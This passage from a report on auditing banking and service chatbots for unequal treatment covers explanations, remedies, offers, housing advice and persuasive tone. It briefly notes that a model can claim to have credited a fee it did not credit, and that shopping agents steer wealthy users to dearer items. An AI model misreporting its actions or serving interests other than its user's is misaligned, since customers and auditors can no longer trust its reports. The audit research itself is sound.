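Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy agreed with the real assistant more than 90% of the time on whether a reply was unsure, but two systems that are rarely unsure will agree most of the time even if they are unsure about different messages. A copy could help outside auditors, who often can't send thousands of messages to a company's chatbot. This one had no access to Amazon's product pages, so the researchers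 couldn't use it to test correctness.

A bank can check its own replies similarly, by comparing the due dates, amounts and policies in them with its records. This checks only part of the late-fee reply, because the records don't specify how lenient the bank should be.

### Unequal reasons for the same decision

When a bank refuses a request, the reason it gives is part of the help. Suppose the bank refuses both Walsh and Washington. The model tells Walsh that the bank already waived a fee in March, which she can check and dispute, but it tells Washington only that the refusal is "in line with our policies", so she can't do much with the answer.

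Veldanda had five models explain decisions in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each of the 80 scenarios stated the decision and came in two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of identity. The explanations differed in length by an average of 29.9 words, and all eight measures, including sentiment, hedging and readability, showed highly significant disparities.

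Those results don't show that any group got worse explanations. The study measured the absolute difference in each pair and tested whether it was above zero, which it will be whenever the wording changes. As in FairFund-Bench, random differences could not cancel out, and the study made no comparison within a single group to measure how large they were.

The signed differences are more informative, and only four of the 25 that the paper reports were significant. On average, women got explanations 17.3 words longer than men's. Muslims got about 1.6 fewer separate reasons than Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. In some pairs, Qwen3 32B gave one person fewer than ten words and the other several paragraphs, which is poor service for the first person even if no group consistently gets the shorter answer.

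Mortgage applications provide better evidence. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 8,373 real applications that US lenders had turned down in 2023. Each model received two versions of every application, with the same finances but different neighbourhoods. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other used a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The models approved or denied each application and chose reasons for any denial from a standard list of nine.

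Three of the models denied the applications from minority neighbourhoods more often. The fourth, Mistral 7B, showed almost no gap in decisions, but it gave different reasons. For New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 2.56 when it was white. It chose "Other", which an applicant can't correct or contest, for 51.3% of the Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the white ones.

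Some of the reasons given for denials had no basis in the application. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the matching white ones, although the prompt contained no credit history. Telling the models to be fair could make the reasons vaguer for Black neighbourhoods. Without that instruction, Qwen2.5 chose "Other" in 61.1% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois and 46.2% for white ones. When told to make fair and unbiased decisions, it chose "Other" in 68.1% and 41.7% of denials, respectively.

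A bank should be cautious about applying these percentages to its own model. The study used models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters and a prompt format that didn't match their training. The applications also lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a complete file. But counting standard reasons avoids most of the problems with scoring tone, and the pattern in Mistral's reasons held in most of the states and groups tested.

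### Checking the judge for dialect bias

A judge biased against a dialect could create a gap in scores or hide a real one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides some evidence that models prefer standard English. The researchers split 17,479 tweets in African American English, and their standard English translations, into a beginning and an ending, then tested which ending six open-weight models preferred. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

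All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard endings, even after a beginning in African American English. This may be partly because spellings like "Imma" are rare in any text. When the models had to choose between the two endings, the results were more mixed. Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time, Gemma 3 chose the African American English one 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even. Despite the paper's title, these experiments measure which ending the models prefer, not whether they correct a customer's text.

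The models also labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral in both dialects, which is closer to what a judge does. The researchers tried to exclude changes that a poor translation could explain, and the label still depended on the dialect for 13% of tweets with Gemma 3 and 48% with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama also often changed its label between two African American English versions of the same tweet, so some of its 48% probably reflects inconsistency rather than dialect. The percentages don't show whether the labels for African American English were harsher. However, the paper cites Mire and colleagues, who found a preference for standard English in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training.

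None of these experiments tests a judge of customer service replies, but they give a bank good reason to test its own. A judge usually needs to see the customer's message to decide whether the reply answers it, and the dialect in that message could bias the judge. In a matched guise test, both versions of the request contain the same facts, so the tester can avoid this problem by showing the judge the standard English version with every reply.

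The tester can also measure the judge's bias by attaching the same reply to both versions of the request. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the judge. This approach works for other features of style. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) uses it to test models that evaluate job candidates, adding hedges such as "I think" and "sort of" to answers without changing their meaning.

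People who speak the dialect can notice problems that a word count or a judge would miss. Harvey and colleagues describe a study in which Fleisig and colleagues wrote to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in ten varieties of English and had native speakers of each variety evaluate the replies. The speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to the less prestigious varieties. A condescending reply can be cheerful and polite, so sentiment and courtesy scores might even rate it highly. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers compared endings written by the original models with endings from models that the researchers had adjusted to match the dialect. They flagged 35.2% of the original endings as exaggerated and only 5.1% of the adjusted ones. (Whether customers want a bank to write in their dialect at all is a separate question.)

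Human ratings have weaknesses too. Those three speakers belonged to the research team, although they didn't know which model had written each ending. People also disagree with one another: when three annotators rated how realistic the requests in the Johns Hopkins study were, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tester should measure this agreement first, because a judge can't be expected to match human opinion more closely than people match each other.

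A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still be biased, because correlation can miss a constant penalty for one group. The tester should therefore compare the judge's average score with the human average separately for each group. The human raters should include speakers of the dialect.

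## Measuring leniency, remedies and offers

A customer who asks a bank to refund a late fee cares mostly about what the bank will do. To test whether a model is more lenient with some customers than with others, an auditor has to turn each reply into outcomes that software can compare, such as the amount credited or the documents the customer must send.

### Turning a reply into outcomes

Suppose the model answers the late-fee request with these two invented replies.

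The reply to Walsh reads: "I have credited the $35 fee to your account. If it would help, I can also move your due date or set up automatic payments."

The reply to Washington reads: "We can credit the $35 fee once you set up automatic payments. Please upload a bank statement showing when you sent the payment, and a specialist will review your request."

| Outcome | Reply to Walsh | Reply to Washington |
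|---|---|---|
| Remedy granted | Full credit | None yet |
| Amount credited now | $35 | $0 |
| Conditions | 0 | 1 (automatic payments) |
| Documents demanded | 0 | 1 (bank statement) |
| Escalation to a person | No | Yes |
| Alternatives mentioned | 2 | 0 |

Both replies mention a $35 credit, but Walsh already has hers, while Washington has to change how she pays, find a statement and wait for a decision. Software that only extracts dollar amounts would score the two replies as equal. Automatic payments are optional for Walsh and a condition for Washington, so the auditor has to record how the reply uses each item as well as whether it appears.

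Refusals and conditional promises should count as $0 and stay in the average. Suppose the model gives Walsh a credit in 80 of 100 replies, averaging $30, and gives Washington a credit in 50 of 100 replies, averaging $35. Across all replies, Walsh averages $24 and Washington $17.50, but averaging only the replies that gave a credit would make Washington seem better off.

Escalation is harder to interpret because a human agent may be able to grant more than the model can, or may only add a week's delay. The auditor should record escalation separately and, if possible, find out what the human agent decided. If the model can issue credits, the bank's transaction log is a better source than the reply, because a model can write that it has credited $35 when it has credited $20 or nothing.

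For offers, the auditor can give the model a fixed list, such as ten repayment plans, and record where each recommended plan ranks by total cost. If Walsh and Washington have the same debt and income, but the model recommends the second-cheapest plan to Walsh and the seventh-cheapest to Washington, the gap is five ranks.

### Policies that leave room for judgment

A customer's name or writing style is more likely to influence a decision when the company's policy is open to interpretation. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built a test from ambiguities in Amazon's return policy. For example, the policy accepts items in "unused condition" but doesn't specify whether a jacket worn once indoors is still unused.

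The researchers prepared 40 return requests that the policy allowed an agent to resolve in more than one way, and paired each with ten customer personas. GPT-4o mini played the customer, and each of four models played the service agent for every pairing, which produced 1,600 conversations. Each conversation could end in one of seven ways: a full refund, a partial refund, a refund by gift card, a replacement, a denial, escalation to a person, or the customer giving up.

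All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Individual models also varied between runs of the same scenario. Two runs had the same outcome 69.5% of the time with GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, and 28.6% of the time with gpt-oss-120b, the least consistent. Borkakoty and colleagues take the gap between these figures and the 4.2% as evidence that each model interprets the policy in its own way. Part of the gap is expected by chance, because four results match less often than two. For example, two fair coins match half the time and four match 12.5% of the time.

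Two people who listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially. In cases like these, an auditor therefore can't call an individual decision wrong on its own, and has to look for differences in the decisions given to customers with the same facts.

The researchers ranked outcomes from 0 to 6 by how much they favour the customer. The customer giving up scored 0, a denial 1, escalation 2, a gift card 3, a partial refund 4, a replacement 5 and a full refund 6. An average on this scale can mislead because a model that gives half its customers a full refund and denies the other half averages 3.5, about the same as a model that gives everyone a gift card or a partial refund. Reporting the share of customers who get each outcome is safer.

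The service agent's assigned persona affected its leniency. All four models denied requests most often when the persona was direct and least often when it was very helpful. A bank that edits the tone instruction in its system prompt should therefore test leniency again, even if it hasn't changed the refund policy.

Outcomes also seemed to vary with the customer's personality, favouring the customer's interests over the company's slightly more when the persona was neurotic or extraverted and slightly less when it was agreeable. The strongest correlation was 0.109, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. There were only ten personas, and they also differed in age, income and purchase history, so any of those could be responsible.

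*DRIP-R* also shows that an LLM judge can be unreliable at coding remedies. Its judge, GPT-5.4, chose the same label as people had agreed on, out of seven possible outcomes, only 56% of the time. For the main results, the researchers instead had the service agent state the final outcome itself.

Giving the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity raised their average score for following the policy by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Borkakoty and colleagues didn't test whether such rules also reduce differences in how the agents treat customers, but an older study suggests they might.

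### Price advice and the effect of a number

Haim and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models how much to offer a named seller for a bicycle, a car or a house, where a lower offer is worse for the seller. They also asked about starting salaries, elections, chess matches and sports drafts. Across these questions, names associated with white men got the most favourable answers and names associated with Black women got the least favourable.

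The researchers varied how much information the prompt included. In the car example, the model got either no details, only the make, model and year, or those details plus an estimated market value. The descriptive details had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gap between names. Adding the estimated value removed the gap in most scenarios. A bank could similarly tell its model that the standard credit for a first late fee is $35, instead of letting it choose an amount.

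The main model in that study was a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. Later tests have mostly found smaller gaps between names, or none. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, found that average salary advice was usually about the same for typically Black and typically white names. These tests used newer models and different questions, so they don't show that the gap in price advice has disappeared.

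### Complaints in 36 writing styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest's complaint audit, left the models less room for judgment. They could choose no action, a non-monetary action such as correcting a record, or money. The complaints came from the public database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini rewrote them in the 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social class. Each then chose remedies for its own versions. A third system, Jev, also chose remedies, but it returns a probability for each one instead of writing text.

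Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then finalised the hypotheses and analysis code before running the analysis once on 1,000 new complaints. This prevents a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the one that happens to find a difference. Nine of the 12 predicted differences held up, all favouring older, college-educated or higher-class styles. Urban, suburban and rural styles made no detectable difference.

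The largest gap in monetary remedies on the new complaints was 0.47 percentage points, or about five complaints in every 1,000. It was between GPT-4o mini's decisions for college-educated and high-school styles, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.95. When Priest combined all 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o mini's gap between the highest and lowest social class was 0.84 points (95% interval 0.56 to 1.11). The finding that every gap was within half a point therefore applies only to the 1,000 new complaints, and the true gap for class may be somewhat larger.

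Two styles of the same complaint got different decisions about money much more often than these gaps might suggest.

| System | Pairs of styles with different decisions | Complaints where at least one style got a different decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

Most complaints got the same decision in all 36 styles, so the disagreements came from a minority of borderline complaints. For GPT-4o mini, two styles of the same contested complaint got different decisions about 26% of the time (3.8% divided by 14.6%). Wording is therefore much more likely to change the decision in a borderline case than the overall rate suggests.

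Altered facts explain little of this instability. Priest excluded every rewrite that either of the two fact-checking models had flagged or that contained a different dollar amount. GPT-4o mini still gave the two styles in a pair different decisions 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% before the exclusions.

In the positive controls, GPT-4o mini granted money 91.5 percentage points more often when a complaint documented a costly bank error than when the customer was at fault. The effect of the facts was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o mini and 387 times for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini responded less to the facts than GPT-4o mini did, but its ratio is higher because its largest style gap was only about 0.003 on a scale where no action is 0, non-monetary action is 1 and money is 2.

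These ratios are only partly reassuring. A documented bank error and a customer's own mistake are about as different as two complaints can be, so the ratios don't show how the effect of style compares with that of an ordinary fact, such as whether the customer phoned before the due date.

Priest also examined which features of the writing accounted for the gaps. GPT-4o mini's education gap was 0.032 on the same scale. Vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features accounted for 0.014 of it, the organisation of the complaint for 0.010, and content, such as the evidence cited, for only 0.002. The gap didn't seem to depend on GPT-4o mini correctly guessing the writer's education. When asked, the model labelled 92% of the rewrites as college-educated, although half were in a high-school style. OLMo similarly reacted to dialect without identifying the speaker's race.

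### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If style causes the gaps, a company could try removing it before the model decides. Priest tested this on 500 of the new complaints. GPT-4o mini rewrote all 36 versions of each complaint in plain, neutral and polite English, with events in chronological order, and the systems decided again. In the table, a positive gap means the systems favoured the older, college-educated or higher-class style.

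| System and gap (0 to 2 scale) | As written | After standard rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, education | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini, social class | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Jev, age | 0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, education | 0.008 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o mini's gaps fell by 94% and 87%, but two of Jev's gaps reversed direction and ended up nearly as large as before. The rewriting also left some traces of the original style, especially in vocabulary. A company that adopts this method therefore has to test it with its own model.

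GPT-4o mini's improvement looks smaller when measured by monetary remedies. The education gap in these remedies fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the class gap fell only from 0.80 to 0.42. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions, though Jev's reversal appeared again.

Rewriting each text into a standard version also didn't make decisions detectably more consistent, perhaps because each rewrite is one more paraphrase. When GPT-4o mini judged three standard versions of each text and took the majority decision, the rate of disagreement between styles fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

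Both systems responded to major changes in the facts about as strongly after the rewriting as before. At least one of the two auditing models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts, but both did in only 0.2%. The standardised complaints were also less emotional, which could hide signs that a customer is in distress. Priest recommends using them only for the automated decision and keeping the originals for the record and for human reviewers.

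### What three labels leave out

The prompt in the complaint audit defined each remedy and included how often banks had used it in the past (66% no action, 31% non-monetary action and 3% money). This leaves the models less discretion than a typical customer service prompt does. The remedy categories also give a $5 credit and a full refund the same label. In the original late-fee example, Walsh's $35 and Washington's $20 would both count as money, and so would any credit that came with conditions.

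The two GPT models also returned a short explanation and a list of any information they still needed. Priest analysed only the remedies, but the lists could show whether some styles more often prompt a request for documents. The small gaps between styles are good evidence about which of three remedies a model picks, but weak evidence about the amount, the conditions and the effort required of the customer when a model replies in free text.

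Measuring only a yes-or-no outcome can miss a lot, as a study of car insurance claims shows. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models 1,388 claims, each with a photograph of the damage and details of the vehicle and its coverage. They set the gender field to male, female, non-binary or not specified, and varied whether the prompt included the claimant's name and a written account of the accident. Each model decided whether the claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay.

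With GPT-4o, seven comparisons between gender fields showed a significant difference. All seven were in the amount awarded, so an audit of eligibility alone would have missed them. When the prompt included a name but no account of the accident, GPT-4o awarded men $128 more than women on average. When the prompt included both, none of the six models showed a significant difference between men and women.

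GPT-4o's largest gaps involved claimants who hadn't specified a gender. It awarded them $142 to $288 more than other claimants in five comparisons. These differences appeared only in prompts that included a name, and the study used only one name for each gender field: James, Mary, Alex and, for claimants without a specified gender, Taylor. The name "Taylor" may therefore have caused the differences, rather than the blank gender field. GPT-4o also awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men, but only when the prompt left names out, so a name can't explain that gap.

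GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each showed one significant difference, and Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude models showed none. Huang and colleagues conclude that a company should repeat its audit whenever it changes its model or prompt, which seems sensible given how much GPT-4o's gaps depended on the prompt.

### Dearer offers to wealthier users

The largest gaps in recent tests were in offers, and those tests used wealth as the identity cue. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. Such an agent is supposed to serve the user, not the seller, so it has no obvious reason to recommend a higher price.

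The researchers gave 13 models three fixed inventories of 200 items each: flights from Denver to Chicago for $91 to $883, health insurance plans for $85 to $1,350 a month, and doctoral programmes in computer science. They created 32 users, all named Alex, who were either wealthy or poor and also differed in employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination of these five attributes appeared once, so the wealthy and poor groups were otherwise balanced. The agent could look up the user's profile before recommending five items, and the researchers recorded the average price of the five.

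| Model | Extra for wealthy users, flight | Extra for wealthy users, insurance per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5 nano | $13 | $56 |

These figures are averages over four kinds of request: one with no preference about price, one for the cheapest option, one for the best quality and one with a price limit. Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthy users in every category with enough valid data.

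A few very expensive flights can distort an average price, so the researchers also calculated each item's percentile rank in the inventory, from cheapest to most expensive. When the request expressed no preference about price, recommendations based on a wealthy user's profile ranked 35.9 percentile points higher than those made without any information about the user. Recommendations based on a poor user's profile ranked only 2.4 points lower.

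This isn't necessarily bad for wealthy users, who may prefer a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on requests for the cheapest flight. For those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 with GPT-5 and $20 with Claude Opus 4.8, so most of the difference in those two models' recommendations came from less specific requests. A limit such as "under $200" left the models less to decide, as the estimated car value did, and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

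Hiding the financial part of the user's profile also narrowed the gap in flight prices, to between −$11 and $17 for every model. Hiding employment instead of finances raised GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial information.

Agents could also work out a user's wealth from emails. The gap in flight prices was $248 when Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two of ten emails, and $59 when it had the full inbox. The researchers suggest that an agent limited to two emails opens the ones about money, and that the other messages in a full inbox weaken their effect. None of the models showed a significant gap when they had only the subject lines.

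The contrast in wealth was extreme. One version of a tax email mentioned $847,000 in capital gains, and the other mentioned wages of $31,400 and a tax credit for low earners. Ordinary customers differ less, so the gaps in how a model treats them are probably smaller. Still, a bank's model often has a customer's balance and income in its prompt, and a bank earns more if customers choose more expensive products. The bank could run the same test on its own cards or loans, including the customer's finances only when they affect which products are suitable.

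### Apartments from a list and ZIP codes from memory

Two audits of housing advice reached opposite conclusions about race, and only one gave the models a fixed list to choose from. In that audit, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave three models 150 invented renters in New York, each with a list of 120 real apartments, 40 of which met the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commute. The models recommended five apartments for each version of a renter, who had no name, a typically white name, a typically Black name or a housing voucher.

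Of 48 comparisons with the version that had no name, 47 showed no significant difference. The exception favoured renters with vouchers, to whom Claude Opus 5 recommended apartments that were $27.60 a month cheaper relative to the best options on the list. The names also made no significant difference to the income or racial makeup of the recommended neighbourhoods.

In Lo's main test, typically Black names raised the rent measure by an average of $7.82, with a p-value of 0.532. This implies a standard error of about $12.50 and a 95% interval from roughly −$17 to $32. Lo cautions that the test would probably have detected only rent differences above about $350 a month, which would make it nearly useless for this purpose, but the reported p-values imply much better precision. The $350 seems to describe how much the difference varied between individual renters rather than the uncertainty in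 the average. If so, the audit rules out all but small average effects of a name on rent.

The models clearly responded to the positive control, a change in the renter's stated priority. They recommended rents $646 a month lower to renters who put rent first than to those who put commute first.

GPT-5.6 Luna treated renters equally but often gave them poor advice. Even when renters put rent first, it recommended apartments that cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones on the list. For 39% of its recommendations in the main test, another apartment on the list was better on rent, commute or bedrooms and no worse on the others. That percentage ranged from 17.6% to 51.1% as Lo changed the size and makeup of the list, while the extra rent stayed between $518 and $564. A bank that compares offers over time should therefore keep the set of available offers fixed and report dollar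 gaps along with ranks.

For *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), working for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to suggest five ZIP codes to a home buyer in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompt included no list of ZIP codes to choose from, and it either said the buyer was Black, Hispanic or white or gave no race. The researchers then checked whether a model recommended a ZIP code more often when more of its residents shared the buyer's race. Directing buyers towards or away from areas because of race is called steering, and US fair housing law prohibits it.

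In all four cities, at least one model steered Black and white buyers towards areas with more residents of their own race. The same happened to Hispanic buyers in three cities. More models usually did this when the buyer stated a lifestyle preference. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent Black buyers who wanted a family home to majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They sent other buyers with the same preference mostly to North Side ZIP codes. When buyers gave a budget and a distance limit, the models mostly didn't steer them by race, except in Houston.

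The correlations are weaker evidence than the Chicago example. Samad and colleagues calculated them separately for each race, so a model that recommended the same mostly white ZIP codes to everyone would appear to steer white buyers. The Chicago example compares buyers who differ only in race, so it doesn't have this problem.

The fixed list may explain why Lo found no steering by name, since the models couldn't suggest other neighbourhoods. But the audits also used different models and identity cues, and Weeber and colleagues found far more gaps with stated identities than with names. Neither audit tested the same models with and without a list, so the cause is uncertain. A bank whose model sometimes picks from a list of products and sometimes gives open-ended advice should test both, because one may show gaps even if the other doesn't.

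## Measuring persuasive pressure

A model can offer Walsh and Washington the same repayment plan and still press Washington harder to accept it. In the original late-fee example, only Washington's message asked for payment today and warned about her credit record. An audit can measure how forceful a message's wording is, which tactics it uses, or how much it changes what customers do. These measures can give different results. "We'd hate for you to lose the account you've worked so hard to keep" is gently worded but contains a threat, while the blunter "Pay by Friday" may only repeat the due date on the bill. Either message may have no effect on whether customers pay.

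### An index of forceful wording

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) proposes a measure of forceful wording called the Persuasion Bias Index. It has three parts:

Agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) / (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

Certainty = (certainty words − hedges) / (certainty words + hedges)

Imperatives = 0.1 × number of commands

The index is the sum of three scores, for verbs, certainty words and hedges. A dictionary sorts verbs by how much control they attribute to their subject. Certainty words include "will", "must" and "definitely", and hedges include "might", "could" and "perhaps". A positive total indicates assertive wording, and a negative total tentative wording.

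Suppose software finds the following in two invented payment reminders.

| | First reminder | Second reminder |
|---|---|---|
| High-agency and low-agency verbs | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Agency | (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 | (2 − 2) / 4 = 0 |
| Certainty words and hedges | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Certainty | (2 − 2) / 4 = 0 | (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5 |
| Commands | 3 | 1 |
| Imperatives | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
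| Index | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The first reminder scores 1.2 points higher on the index, and only 0.2 of that comes from its extra commands. Because agency and certainty are proportions, a message with one "must" and no hedges gets the same certainty score as a message with five. That score is 1, which adds as much to the index as ten commands.

### Climate messages for men and women

Islam used the index on messages about energy policy. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large each wrote 440 messages of about 50 words, encouraging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each prompt specified a theme, such as patriotism or the economy, and the reader's gender, age group and U.S. region.

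| Model | Index, messages to women | Index, messages to men | Gap | Commands per message, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 2.35 and 2.20 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.17 and 2.10 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 2.30 and 2.10 |

The gaps were statistically significant for GPT-4o and Llama but not for Mistral. The most consistent difference was in certainty, where messages to men scored 0.12 to 0.14 points higher with all three models. But messages to women contained slightly more commands, and this difference was significant with Mistral. These opposing differences aren't visible in the overall index, so an auditor should report its three parts separately.

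The agency scores are less reliable because only 70 of Llama's 440 messages contained a verb that the dictionary classed as high or low in agency. The reported averages imply that the index scored the other 370 as zero, which treats missing information as neutral wording.

The paper's summary describes messages to younger people as more assertive, but none of the models had its highest index for the youngest group, aged 18 to 24. GPT-4o and Llama scored highest for people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral for people over 65. When Islam compared those two older groups, only GPT-4o's difference was significant.

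These results come from a very different setting than a bank's late-fee messages. The prompts stated the reader's gender and age and asked the models to write for that kind of reader, so some tailoring was following instructions. A bank's model usually gets weaker cues and no request to tailor its messages. Islam also cautions that the size of the differences may depend on the topic, and that the index doesn't measure whether a message changes anyone's behaviour.

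### Messages the index misjudges

Some of the paper's examples get strange scores. One message urges women to "lead the charge" and tells them that "together, we can power progress". It scored −1.7, among the most tentative of Mistral's messages, partly because the index counts "can" as a hedge. Another message got the highest possible certainty score because it ends with "Shall we?" and "shall" is on the list of certainty words. The software also seems to have counted "trips", in a phrase about fishing trips, as a high-agency verb.

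A more serious problem for customer messages is that the index doesn't distinguish forceful wording that helps the customer from forceful wording that hurts them. Suppose Walsh and Washington both qualify for a hardship plan that would pause their payments, and the model sends them these messages.

The message to Walsh reads: "You qualify for our hardship plan. Call us by Friday and we will pause your payments. You will pay no late fees."

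The message to Washington reads: "We know money can be tight. Perhaps you could pay $50 today? That might give you some peace of mind."

If we leave out verbs of agency, Walsh's message scores 1 for certainty and 0.1 for its one command, for a total of 1.1. Washington's has four hedges, no certainty words and no commands, so it scores −1. An auditor using the index would conclude that the model pressed Walsh harder, although Washington is the one the model asked for money without mentioning the plan.

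Legally required wording causes a similar error. If the law requires the bank to write "You must report a billing error within 60 days", the word "must" raises the score, even though the sentence informs customers of a right. In the threat "We may report this debt to the credit bureaus", the word "may" lowers the score because it is a hedge. Such threats are often tentative because the bank may not have decided what to do.

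An auditor can avoid some of these errors by removing required sentences before scoring and comparing only messages that contain the same facts and options. The index is then a reasonable measure of style. Its scores barely correlated with sentiment in Islam's data, so it measures something that the usual tone measures miss.

### Nineteen kinds of persuasive language

A larger study used an LLM judge instead of word lists. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for short persuasive messages, such as one asking a "female coworker" or a "male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They used 150 such requests and another 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience.

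GPT-4o compared the two versions of each text on 19 categories, including emotional appeals, flattery and warmth, urgency, appeals to authority and directness. It scored each category from −3 (much more in one text) to +3 (much more in the other). The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. For each model, they then averaged the signed scores in each category across all requests and tested whether the scores leaned towards one gender.

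The models followed much the same pattern. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on relationships, and those for men more direct, logical and focused on goals. In Llama 3.3's political arguments, "family" appeared 62 times in the texts for women and 32 times in those for men, while "freedom" appeared 14 and 35 times. The differences in its personal messages were smaller. For example, it used "wonderful" 12 times for women and 3 times for men.

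The judge's scores are harder to interpret as effect sizes because its prompt said to avoid zero for even a minor difference. The study also adds up the absolute values of the 19 averages to get a total "gender gap" for each model, so random differences can't cancel out, as in FairFund-Bench. The direction of the differences is much better supported. A second judge from another company produced a similar pattern, and replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the results. People also chose the texts for women as warmer and the texts for men as more direct, although they often disagreed about individual pairs.

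Pauli and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini write the personal messages in 15 other languages, keeping the requests in English. The gender differences mostly went in the same direction in every language. The total gap in Chinese was significantly larger than in any other language except English, and the gaps didn't track gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages. As a check, the researchers translated the messages into English and had GPT-4o judge them again. The total gap changed by less than 15% for 13 of the 15 languages, but by about half for Vietnamese. The researchers tested only one model, so the result may not hold for others.

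This is good evidence that models change their persuasive style when told the reader's gender, but weaker evidence that they put more pressure on one gender. Urgency and appeals to authority, the categories closest to pressure, didn't differ consistently by gender. The category for emotional appeals combines joy and bonding with guilt and fear, so a high score could reflect either encouragement or a guilt trip. The system prompt also described the model as a skilled rhetorician who knew how to persuade different target groups, which invites tailoring.

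Some models refused some of the requests. GPT-5 refused 85% of those for arguments aimed at women and 69% of those for arguments aimed at men, though it wrote all the personal messages. A bank can't count on refusals like these, because its prompts would normally contain a customer record with a name in it, not an instruction to target women.

The researchers also compared requests in which the sender had a sincere reason with requests in which the sender pretended to have one. The responses varied by model, but messages with a pretended reason tended to be more emotional and playful, while sincere ones were more formal. A friendly tone therefore doesn't guarantee that a message is honest.

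### Coding the tactics

An auditor has to look for specific tactics to find out whether the model threatened Washington or failed to mention the hardship plan. The examples in this coding scheme are invented.

| Tactic | Example | What the auditor needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "You have until midnight to settle this." | Whether the deadline is real |
| Threat | "We may close your account." | Whether the bank would take this step at this stage |
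| Guilt | "Other customers end up covering unpaid bills." | Whether the message blames the customer or only states the debt |
| Flattery | "You've always been one of our most reliable customers." | Whether the praise supports a request for money |
| Request for a promise | "Can you promise to pay $50 on Friday?" | Whether the customer can afford it |
| Withheld alternative | A request for the full balance | Whether the customer qualifies for an option that the message leaves out |

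Most checks for persuasive pressure require the account record as well as the message. Coders can't tell from the text alone whether a message withheld an alternative, so they need a list of the options open to that customer. The auditor can then treat each tactic as a yes-or-no outcome and compare it across names with a paired test. Real and invented deadlines should have separate codes, since a real deadline is useful information.

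*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the tactics human debt collectors used in 1,000 conversations with debtors at a financial technology company, though for a different purpose. A language model picked out the tactics, software grouped similar ones, and experts refined the groups into nine categories. Most are routine, such as verifying the debtor's identity, assessing their finances or negotiating a plan. The ones most relevant to pressure are "constructive challenge" (pointed questions about delay), "ethical appeal" (an appeal to responsibility and integrity) and "legal deterrent" (a warning about legal action).

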